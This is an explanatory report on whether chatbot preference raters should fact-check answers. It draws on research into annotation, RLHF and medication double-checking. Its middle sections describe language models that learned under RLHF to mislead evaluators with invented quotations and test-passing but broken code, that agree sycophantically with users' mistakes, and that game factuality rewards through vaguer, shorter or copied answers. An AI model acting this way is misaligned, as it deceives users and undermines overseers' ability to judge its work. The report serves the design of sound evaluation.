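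Other work agrees more closely with the 2023 findings. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbot answers became more plausible and fluent. Plausibility, however, depends on content as well as style. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an answer without sources or an explanation agreed with 78.2 per cent of wrong answers and 67.2 per cent of right ones. They also spent less time on the wrong answers. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot, and they warn that the result probably doesn't generalise. But it shows that a false claim can be convincing, whatever its tone, because it fits what people already believe.

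A confident tone can be useful if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), researchers chose the type of explanation according to the model's confidence, and people's trust in the answers then came closer to the models' accuracy. This approach requires a model whose confidence helps predict whether its answers are right, and the model's developer has to implement it. A company organising raters can instead change what the raters see.

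### Showing the checker less of the answer

If fluent prose misleads people, a company can remove most of it before the fact-check. For example, the checker would receive the claim "The Suez Canal opened in November 1867" without the surrounding sentences about great engineering feats and the voyage around Africa. This would not help with a false claim that is convincing on its own, and the checker may sometimes need the surrounding text to understand a claim.

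Some recent studies use forms that partly separate each claim from the surrounding text. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) showed annotators one claim, the sentence it came from, the neighbouring sentences and up to ten search results. They had to judge whether the supplied evidence supported the claim, without using their own knowledge, and could answer that it was inconclusive. Even so, they agreed with one another on only roughly 78 to 84 per cent of the claims.

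*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes three annotators who read the whole answer but had to record the web address and passage behind their verdict on each claim. Two other people then judged 50 of the claims using only the claim and the passage. Both matched the original label in 94 per cent of cases. Since they did not see the full answer, its style probably had little influence on most of the original verdicts. However, they relied on passages the first annotators had chosen, so they could not tell whether those annotators had missed better evidence.

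Verification this careful cost about $7.50 per claim, or $45 for the six claims in answer A. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to verify an entire biography.

Checking smaller pieces of text doesn't remove all errors. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters judged one sentence at a time and spent about two and a half minutes on each, but still got a quarter of their verdicts wrong. The researchers did not vary the writing style, so their results cannot show how many of these mistakes came from the wording.

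Fluent text in the evidence can also mislead a checker. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking AI answers: the full source document, passages retrieved from it, and a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People with the retrieved passages worked faster than those with the full document and did about as well. People with the explanations also worked quickly, but they trusted them too much and made more mistakes, and long answers could make this worse. Jain and colleagues likewise found that search results and quotations led to more appropriate trust than a display that added the machine's reasoning, verdict and confidence. A company that wants to limit the influence of style should therefore give its checkers the source passages without a polished explanation of what they prove.

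## What does a model learn from ratings that nobody fact-checked?

An error that raters overlook doesn't lower an answer's rating. What the model learns depends on how often raters overlook errors and whether another part of the reward penalizes those errors.

### How large does the penalty for an error have to be?

A simplified version of the Suez comparison, with invented figures, shows the sizes involved. A polished answer with a false claim competes against a plain answer that is true. Each rater has a probability d of spotting the error. Those who spot it pick the true answer and the others pick the polished one, so the false answer wins a share 1 − d of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores that reproduce this share differ by

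r_false − r_true = ln((1 − d)/d)

If 30 per cent of raters spot the error (d = 0.3), the false answer scores about 0.85 higher than the true one. The scores are equal at 50 per cent, and above that the true answer scores higher.

A lead of 0.85 means the false answer wins 70 per cent of comparisons, but the trained model may give it far more often. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for straying from the starting model. If a model starts out giving each answer half the time, training it to completion multiplies the odds of the false answer by e^(lead/β). With β = 1, the odds become 7 to 3, the same as the raters' votes. With β = 0.1, they become about 4,800 to 1, so the model almost always gives the false answer.

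Now suppose the company adds a separate accuracy checker and subtracts λ points from every answer the checker flags. The checker flags 80 per cent of false answers and 10 per cent of true ones, so on average a false answer loses 0.8λ and a true one loses 0.1λ. This narrows the gap by 0.7λ, so λ must exceed 0.85/0.7, or about 1.2, to reverse the ranking at d = 0.3.

If the company saves money by checking only a tenth of the answers and records the rest as clean, its data will contain flags on 8 per cent of false answers and 1 per cent of true ones. The penalty then narrows the gap by only 0.07λ, so λ must exceed about 12.

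| Raters who spot the error | Lead of the false answer | λ needed if every answer is checked | λ needed if a tenth are checked and the rest count as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 3.1 | 31 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 50% | 0 | Any positive weight | Any positive weight |
| 70% | −0.85 | None | None |

With a weight of 12, a true answer that the checker flagged by mistake would lose 12 points, far more than any lead in the table. The company can avoid needing such a large weight by recording unchecked answers as unchecked. If it picks the answers to check at random and estimates the flag rates from those alone, the weight it needs falls back to about 1.2, although the estimates use a tenth as much data.

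The example assumes that a rater who misses the error always prefers the polished answer, that the reward model fits this one pair exactly, and that the checker is no more lenient with polished answers than with plain ones. It also treats d and the flag rates as fixed. This is probably the least realistic assumption, because the model's answers change during training and may start to contain errors that raters and checkers are worse at catching.

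Automated checkers have shown this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical and scientific questions. One AI system marked their answers against a list of criteria, and a stronger panel judged which marks the answers deserved. When the cheap GPT-4o-mini did the marking, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Between the first and last measurements, the share of newly awarded marks that were wrong rose by 26 percentage points in medicine and 12 in science. With a stronger marker, GPT-OSS-120B, this share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. A company that measures its checker's flag rates before training could therefore set λ too low.

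Leniency matters because a wrong answer that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a correct one, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets out formally. For *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a small model against checkers that were too lenient while an exact checker recorded the true reward. In every replication run, training with the main lenient checker led to lower true reward than training with exact checks. A program could decide every case in their task, which is rarely possible for factual answers. Still, recording unchecked answers as clean makes a checker lenient in much the same way.

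### Training can make errors harder to spot

People's ability to spot a model's errors can also change as the model is trained. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from the same model before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had written each one. In one task, based on the reading test QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes. In the other task, based on a set of programming problems called APPS, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

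The 35 evaluators for the reading task came from Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

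| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% and 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The first column of results covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall, evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in table order, but hardly more answers were correct. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF.

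The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF. The increase in mistakes was not due to a few easily fooled people, since between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes when judging the trained model's output.

After training, the model was more convincing when it was wrong. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with an invented quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent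 of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of them and was easier to recognise as wrong.

In the first row, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59 to 35 per cent. If raters caught errors at those rates in the worked example, the true answer would lead by 0.36 before training, but the false answer would lead by 0.62 afterwards. This is only a rough conversion, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged single answers. If a company gathers fresh ratings after each round of training, those ratings could become less reliable each time.

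The experiment gives only limited evidence about who should check the facts, because its evaluators were already doing a fact-checker's job. They judged only whether answers were correct, and they had the source in front of them. A separate team that read the same arguments in three minutes would face the same difficulty. But three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), which most people need about 15 minutes to read. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or test more capable evaluators. Their models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and are now old.

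The reading model may also have had little chance to become more accurate. Its listed training inputs include the question and the answer options but not the passage. Without the passage, it could hardly find better evidence, so persuasion would be the easiest way to earn a reward. However, the researchers describe the model as picking fragments from the passage, so it is unclear what it could see.

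### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

An answer can also get a higher rating by telling users what they already believe, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

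To see whether human ratings encourage this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's published helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, which conflict with the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

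For the next experiment, the researchers wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a common misconception and asks for a comment. They compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to two truthful ones: a bare correction, and a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher than it 45 per cent of the time.

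The 95 per cent figure partly reflects a preference for explanations, since the bare correction explained so little. The agreeable answers were also exceptionally persuasive, because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and used another reward model to pick the best. The 45 per cent figure better indicates what happens when both answers are well written, but it applies only to the hardest cases.

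Five crowdworkers also compared each agreeable answer with the explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers had barred them from using the internet or checking facts in any other way, so this part of the study measures how well people rate answers without fact-checking. It had no group with web access, so it cannot show how much checking would have helped. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, which should have made it easier for them to prefer the correction.

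*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three sets of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing was appropriate. So preference data do not always reward flattery, and the pressure to agree depends on the subject, the user and how the company collected the ratings.

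Training can amplify even a local bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains theoretically how a tendency to favour agreement enters the reward through comparisons, and when stronger training amplifies it more than it amplifies truthfulness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured a related effect in Llama 3 8B. Researchers gave the model information that was positive, negative or missing, and recorded what it told the user. After RLHF, the model made more over-optimistic claims, and deception increased most where the information was missing.

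### Rewarding answers that pass a fact-check

A developer can instead put the result of a fact-check into the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared several rewards on Qwen3-8B in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. One came from an AI judge that scored overall quality from 0 to 10 without looking anything up. When the researchers corrected a factual error in a sample answer, the judge increased its score by only 0.1. Training on this judge's scores raised the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent.

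Their own method gives an answer 1 point if a checking model finds nothing in it that contradicts a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. This cut the share of false claims to 37.5 per cent. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were false.

On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model answered "I don't know" 55 per cent of the time. Its wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per cent of questions, and its correct answers fell from about 20 to 18 per cent. A student checking a date is probably better off with the trained model, but someone looking for leads may prefer a guess.

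In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta split each answer into claims and checked them through Google Search. They cut the time to check an answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds, fast enough to check answers during training. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with different rewards. In the table, precision is the share of claims that the evidence supported, and the win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

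| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second and third rewards made answers more accurate and detailed but worse overall, because the model learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a user asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding answers that an AI judge preferred to the original model's answers mostly solved this problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points.

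This supports keeping some judgement of overall quality in the reward even when the facts are checked. In these experiments, though, an AI system judged the quality, and no human checked either the facts or the quality, because of the cost.

### Shorter, vaguer and copied answers

A model can satisfy a fact-check without becoming more useful in several ways, including adding irrelevant facts and, most simply, saying less. In early runs for *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a model rewarded only for supported statements began writing much shorter answers within a few training steps. Another model quickly became better grounded, but covered no more of what the question called for than before training, and sometimes less. Adding a reward for meeting criteria specific to each question kept coverage closer to its original level, though groundedness improved more slowly. Chen, Asai and colleagues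 also saw very short, uninformative answers when they weakened the penalty for straying from the starting model.

Another way is to make claims too general to be wrong. "The Suez Canal opened in the nineteenth century" would pass a check that "November 1867" fails, but it wouldn't help a student who needs the year. Chen, Asai and colleagues found such statements in a model trained to maximise its share of supported claims. Its score on AlpacaEval, an automated test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 53.9.

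Another weakness of rewards for groundedness is that a model can satisfy them by copying from the source. According to *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), common defences against this only shift the problem elsewhere. A human rater would probably notice an answer that merely repeats the user's document, but a program that checks only for support would accept it.

Developers can reward completeness as well. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes preparing a checklist of facts for each question before training, so that a model loses credit for leaving out what it knows. This helps only as far as the checklist covers what users want to know.

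### Do the gains hold up?

The evidence that casts the most doubt on these methods comes from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which rebuilt five published methods, including FLAME and the Meta method, and reproduced none in full. FLAME's gain in accuracy did reproduce, with a FActScore of 54.2 per cent against the published 47.9. But its win rate against the baseline was 37.7 per cent, not the published 51.2, so the claim that it improved accuracy without reducing helpfulness did not hold. Some of the drop may be due to the substitutes the researchers had to use for unreleased reward models and a retired AI judge.

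They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and tested the results in the same way. No method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. The FAITH method had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4 per cent, but its answers were so short that they averaged 0.4 supported claims. The researchers concluded that the rewards mostly favoured length, format or brevity.

These results weaken the case for factuality rewards but don't settle it. The researchers trained each method once, on a small model and with less computing power than the original teams used. They reproduced the Meta method in its original set-up for only a tenth of the published training, and they say that this tests the training budget, not the method. They did not test the all-or-nothing reward. Changing the source of evidence also affected the scores more than changing the method did. Checking biographies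 against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points, and measurement differences of that size could hide a real gain.

### Can correctness rewards repair what ratings miss?

A company could reasonably object, as Google did over Bard, that it has other ways to make answers accurate besides ratings. If later training penalises false claims, an error that raters missed may do no lasting harm, and making every rater check facts would waste money.

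Wen and colleagues provide some of the best support for this. They repeated their training with a reward for answers that were actually correct and tested the results on 160 of the original questions. Correctness improved, and evaluators' false approvals rose much less than under the original rewards. On the reading task, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing because it had not been rewarded for persuading anyone, and evaluators often chose "unsure". Chen, Asai and colleagues also started from a model that its developer had finished training, and they cut its false claims by more than a third. So a correctness reward can improve a model that has already had other training.

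But a second signal can correct errors in the ratings only if it covers those same errors. Claude 2's reward model combined human judgements of helpfulness with AI judgements of harmlessness, which offered little protection against a wrong date that looked harmless. Wen and colleagues could reward correctness because their tasks came with answer keys, which most questions to a chatbot don't have. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded any training question for which they found fewer than three web pages. Their reward also penalises only contradictions, so it misses a false claim that no retrieved page mentions. Raters' preferences may remain the main signal on obscure subjects, where raters are least likely to notice mistakes.

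An experiment could test the objection. Researchers would train four copies of one model: the first on ratings from people who do not check facts, the second on ratings from people who do, the third on unchecked ratings plus a separate accuracy penalty, and the fourth on unchecked ratings plus a penalty based on checking a tenth of the answers. Experts who had no part in the training would then count the false claims and the relevant true ones in each copy's answers, with no time limit. The test should include questions with little online evidence. If the third copy did as well as the second on those questions, companies would have good reason to let raters judge quality and move the fact-checking elsewhere.

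A developer could run a cheaper version on models it already has by making the same counts before and after preference training, and again after any correctness training. That would show whether the ratings added errors and whether the correctness training removed them.

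## What goes wrong when accuracy is another team's job?

Handing fact-checking to another team can leave errors uncorrected. Raters may stop looking for mistakes because they expect the checkers to find them. The checkers may see only some of the answers, define errors differently from the raters, or reach their verdicts after the raters' preferences have gone into the training data. Raters who never learn what their ratings are for may also see little reason to look anything up.

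Little published research measures these problems in preference rating. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and from laboratory tasks such as monitoring a machine, where researchers have tested what a second checker adds. These studies show how people behave when they share responsibility, but the effects could be larger or smaller among annotators.

### How adding a team can let more errors through

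In a hypothetical example, 1,000 answers each contain one factual error. Raters responsible for both preferences and facts miss 30 per cent of the errors, so 300 get through. The company then sets up a separate checking team, and the raters relax and miss 600. The checkers are as careful as the raters used to be, but they see only a tenth of the answers, which contain 60 of the 600 missed errors. They catch 42 of those, leaving 558 errors in the data, nearly twice as many as before, even though the company is now paying for an extra team.

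These figures are invented, but the same sum works for any others:

share of errors that get through = m_r × (1 − c × (1 − m_c))

Here m_r is the share of errors the raters miss, c is the share of answers the checkers see, and m_c is the share of errors in those answers that the checkers miss.

| Arrangement | Raters miss | Checkers see | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accountable rater | 30% | No checkers | 30% |
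| Split, raters relax | 60% | 10% of answers | 56% |
| Split, raters stay careful | 30% | 10% of answers | 28% |
| Split, raters relax | 60% | Every answer | 18% |
| Split, raters stay careful | 30% | Every answer | 9% |

If the raters relax this much, the checkers have to check about 71 per cent of the answers to match the one accountable rater. If a company tells its raters to ignore accuracy, m_r is 100 per cent, and checking a tenth of the answers lets 93 per cent of the errors through.

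The 9 per cent in the last row assumes that raters and checkers make their mistakes independently. In practice, as with majority votes, both will tend to miss errors in the same hard claims. If each group misses 10 per cent of the errors in easy claims and 50 per cent of an equal number in hard claims, 13 per cent of all the errors get past both.

### Each side expects the other to catch it

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task as part of a team than one would alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), by the psychologist Dietlind Cymek, tested for it in people who cross-checked an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. People who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. The combined results of two partners were no better than one person's.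 When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each worked about as carefully as someone working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

After a drop of that size, a rater who normally catches 70 per cent of errors would miss about 47 per cent, so the 60 per cent miss rate in the example is higher than this experiment supports. With the smaller drop, 44 per cent of errors would still get through when the work is split, which is worse than 30 per cent.

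People don't always loaf when someone else is checking the same work. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. Only a tenth of the images contained one, and a coloured frame prompted participants to hurry. In one experiment with 60 people, inspectors working in pairs searched the same images without seeing each other's marks, and each spent as long on an image as people working alone. Individuals found 40 per cent of the targets and pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 65 per cent expected from two independent people. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 per pair against 1.6 for a person alone.

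In the other experiment, with 57 people, the later inspector could see marks that supposedly came from a colleague but actually came from a script. The script marked every target in the first three-quarters of the images and none in the rest. Seeing the marks made the later inspectors quicker, at 7.0 seconds per image compared with 8.9 for people who inspected first. Once the marks stopped, the later inspectors found 34 per cent of the targets, which was not clearly worse than the 36 per cent found by people working alone.

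Annotators may be more at risk than the people in these two experiments, who had only one task. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people checked chemicals while doing two other jobs. Those who could see a reliable partner's ratings cut their own checking substantially. An annotator who judges helpfulness, tone and format as well as facts is in a similar position. The checking team can also become less careful. In another experiment Cymek describes, people proofreading a document spent less time on it and missed more errors when a very reliable colleague had checked it first, but not when the colleague was unreliable.

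The most direct remedy is to measure each person separately with known-answer items. The company mixes answers containing confirmed errors into ordinary work, records who catches the errors, and removes those answers before training. Airports likewise insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, which also counters people's tendency to overlook things they rarely see. Huang and colleagues hid test claims among their specialists' work for a similar reason.

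Fifty planted errors per rater are enough to detect a large drop in care. A rater with a true miss rate of 30 per cent would miss about 15 of them, and one with a rate of 60 per cent would miss about 30. The margin of error is roughly plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the two results would be hard to confuse. If one task in twenty contains a planted error, a rater who completes 200 tasks a week reaches fifty in five weeks.

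Planted errors have to resemble real ones, though. According to Pharmacy Times (2003), independent checkers caught 93 to 97 per cent of artificial errors in simulated pharmacy orders and medication carts. Comparing a label with an order is much easier than checking whether a plausible sentence about history is true, and a company that plants only obvious mistakes will get similarly flattering scores. A good score also doesn't prove that people follow the procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital training exercise, staff correctly handled a median of 6 of the 8 planted hazards but carried out only 1 of the 7 steps in the required double check.

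### When the second check only confirms the first

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain drugs, with disappointing results. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine children's wards. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses almost always did one, but only 36 checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. In 92.5 per cent of cases, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for example by stating a result before the colleague had worked it out.

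The required double checks were not clearly linked to fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

A check can fail even when it covers the right item. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had not yet reached the simulated patient when the nurses did their double check, and the check stopped none of them. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it.

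Checking independently should help, and some experiments suggest it does. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. But the experiment compared two kinds of double check, so it can't show how much better either is than a single careful person.

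*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, compared the two methods in simulated drug rounds. According to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026), independent double checks caught more errors when experienced nurses did them, but not when early-career nurses did. If annotation works the same way, adding another inexperienced rater may achieve little, even if the two raters work independently.

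The older evidence on double-checking is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies, of very uneven quality. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an often-cited comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did. The rate with two nurses was 29 per cent lower, but the researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered for patients.

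*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, another review, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's result only after finishing. Similarly, fact-checkers of chatbot answers would see the answer but not the rater's preference, score or comments. A checker who knows that an experienced rater gave answer A top marks has reason to be less suspicious of a date in it, such as "November 1867".

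### The checking team sees only a sample

A company that checks a tenth of its answers at random can remove at most a tenth of the errors that raters missed, and checking only part of the data can also leave the penalty for errors too weak in training. A random sample is still useful for finding out how many errors remain. The usual formula for the number of answers to check is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

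where p is the expected share of answers with an error, e is the acceptable margin, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. If the company expects errors in about 10 per cent of the answers its raters have passed and wants to know the figure to within 3 percentage points, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 385 answers.

The audit needs to check almost the same number of answers for a batch of 10,000 as for a million. It would cost about $1,540 at the $4 that Min and colleagues paid to check a biography. Narrowing the margin to 2 points raises the number of answers from 385 to 865.

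Auditors miss errors too. If 10 per cent of answers contain errors and auditors overlook 30 per cent of those, they will find errors in only about 7 per cent of answers. The company can correct for this by using known-answer items to measure the share of planted errors that its auditors catch. Dividing 7 per cent by that share, here 70 per cent, gives the true figure of about 10 per cent, assuming auditors rarely flag a correct answer by mistake.

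This audit would examine fewer than 4 per cent of the answers in a batch of 10,000, so it removes hardly any errors by itself. The company has to decide beforehand what to do if the result is bad. For instance, it could recheck the whole batch whenever the estimated error rate exceeds 10 per cent.

Checkers can remove more errors with the same effort if they concentrate on answers that are likely to be wrong or could do harm, such as those about drug doses or legal deadlines. If the tenth of answers they check contains 40 per cent of the errors the raters missed, the share of errors that gets through in the worked example falls from 56 to 43 per cent. The company needs to keep these answers separate from the random audit, because including them would make the overall error rate look too high.

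Evidence from medication safety gives some support for checking selectively. In *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends double checks for selected cases and warns that they offer weak protection on their own. In the hospital study, nurses chose to double-check 416 doses when policy didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for these doses than for doses without a double check. However, Westbrook and colleagues did not assign the checks at random, so the nurses who chose to do them may have been more careful anyway.

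### Two teams with different ideas of an error

Raters and checkers can both work carefully and still reach conflicting verdicts. If the user has supplied the mistaken travel brochure, a rater who checks groundedness passes "1867" and a checker who checks factuality rejects it. Or both notice the wrong film date in the Michael Jackson answer, but the rater treats it as minor, as Google's Bard guidelines did, while the checker counts it like any other error. If the company then subtracts a fixed penalty for every flagged answer, it punishes an error that it told its raters to excuse.

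One written standard for both teams can prevent this. It should cover when an answer has to be factually correct and when it only has to match a supplied text, which sources count, how to treat outdated information, and who settles disputes. It should also define how serious different errors are, with examples. A wrong opening year for the canal would be a major error in answer A, since the user asked for it, but could be a minor one in an answer about Egyptian cooking. Before starting, both teams can mark the same 50 answers separately and use their disagreements to improve the standard's wording.

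An empty box for factual errors on a rating form may mean that the rater checked and found nothing, didn't check, or didn't know enough to judge. A checking team that treats every empty box as a clean result will skip answers nobody has checked. Separate options for "checked, no error found", "not checked" and "cannot assess" would remove the ambiguity.

A "cannot assess" option can also help checkers choose which answers to check. Suppose a rater sees 20 false claims on subjects they don't understand. If the form forces a choice and the rater passes them all, a team that checks a random tenth of answers will receive about two of the claims and probably catch one. If the rater marks all 20 as "cannot assess" and they go to specialists who miss 30 per cent of false claims, the specialists will catch 14. The notes that Gemini's raters add when they don't know a subject could serve the same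 purpose, but only if Google passes those answers to a specialist.

Raters could overuse the "cannot assess" option to save time, especially if they earn a fixed amount per task. The company can pay the same for "cannot assess" as for a verdict, and compare how often different raters choose it on similar questions. It can also include questions with known answers that anyone could check in a minute.

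### Feedback that arrives through an intermediary

The closest evidence from AI annotation comes from IBM. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators for about a year. They worked with a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, in which a model retrieves passages from a collection of documents and bases its answers on them. The annotators created test conversations by writing questions, marking which passages were relevant, searching for better ones and correcting the answers to match. They were therefore producing material as well as judging it, and their task was more about whether the passages supported the answers than whether the answers were true.

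Seven internal annotators worked for the same company as the researchers and could ask them questions by instant message or video call. Forty external annotators worked through an outside firm. The researchers met the firm's representative weekly and handed over feedback in batches, and the representative decided how to pass it on. The external annotators could send questions back only by the same route.

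In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy. The researchers asked both for harder questions that drew on more varied passages, and the groups then diverged. The internal annotators also wrote much longer conversations, so it is fairer to compare the groups per turn (one question and its answer) than per conversation.

| Measure | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, after feedback | Internal, after feedback |
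|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 33 | 53 | 491 | 127 |
| Turns per conversation | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Share of answers corrected | 28% | 41% | 71% | 92% |
| Different relevant passages per turn | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Both groups improved, so indirect feedback worked to some extent. They started with the same number of passages per turn, but the internal group ended with about 30 per cent more. The raw totals, 17.1 passages per conversation against 7.3, exaggerate this difference.

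In a survey of all seven internal and 24 of the external annotators, both groups attached equal importance to being able to edit the model's answers. The external annotators attached less importance to searching for more passages, marking passages as relevant and seeing where an answer overlapped with its source. Some also said that they did the steps in the wrong order, while every internal annotator gave the right one. These answers suggest that the external annotators understood that they should fix the answer, but that some did not understand how much depended on checking the evidence first.

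The two organisations also seem to have had different standards. The outside firm's quality team rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations. IBM's internal annotators then reviewed 251 external conversations and accepted 69 per cent, compared with 87 per cent of the 127 that their own group had written.

Many other differences between the groups could explain these results. IBM paid internal annotators by the hour but paid external ones only for accepted conversations, which rewards speed. Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years' experience, and six were over 60. Of the 24 external annotators who answered the survey, 16 had less than three years' experience. The internal annotators also did the reviewing and may have preferred their own group's work. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not controlled. With only seven internal annotators,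 one unusually thorough person could also shift the averages.

Many of the faults in the external group's finished work were problems the internal annotators had already raised directly. This observation depends less on the comparison. The external annotators never commented on the training materials, so the researchers had to rely on the internal group's questions to improve the instructions for both groups. A company whose raters and checkers work for different suppliers could easily lose such questions.

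Raters may also misunderstand the purpose of their work. Google suggested that some of the Bard contractors who worried about accuracy may have been training the model's tone. If so, nobody had made that clear to them. A company can tell raters whether their labels will train a model or test one, who else will check the facts, and what share of the answers those checkers will see. It can also send each rater a weekly list of the errors they missed, with the evidence. The monitoring experiment suggests that expecting individual feedback is enough to make people more careful. IBM's software gave annotators some feedback as they worked, warning them about missing labels or too few passages.

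### Verdicts that come too late

Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and a checker later reports that A was wrong to say a canal opened in 1867. The training data still records that A beat B. The company could reverse the preference automatically, but that would be wrong if B contained a worse error or the mistake in A hardly mattered. It could delete the comparison, but then it would lose an example of a polished wrong answer against a plain correct one, which reward models need to be trained on. Or it could ask the rater to decide again.

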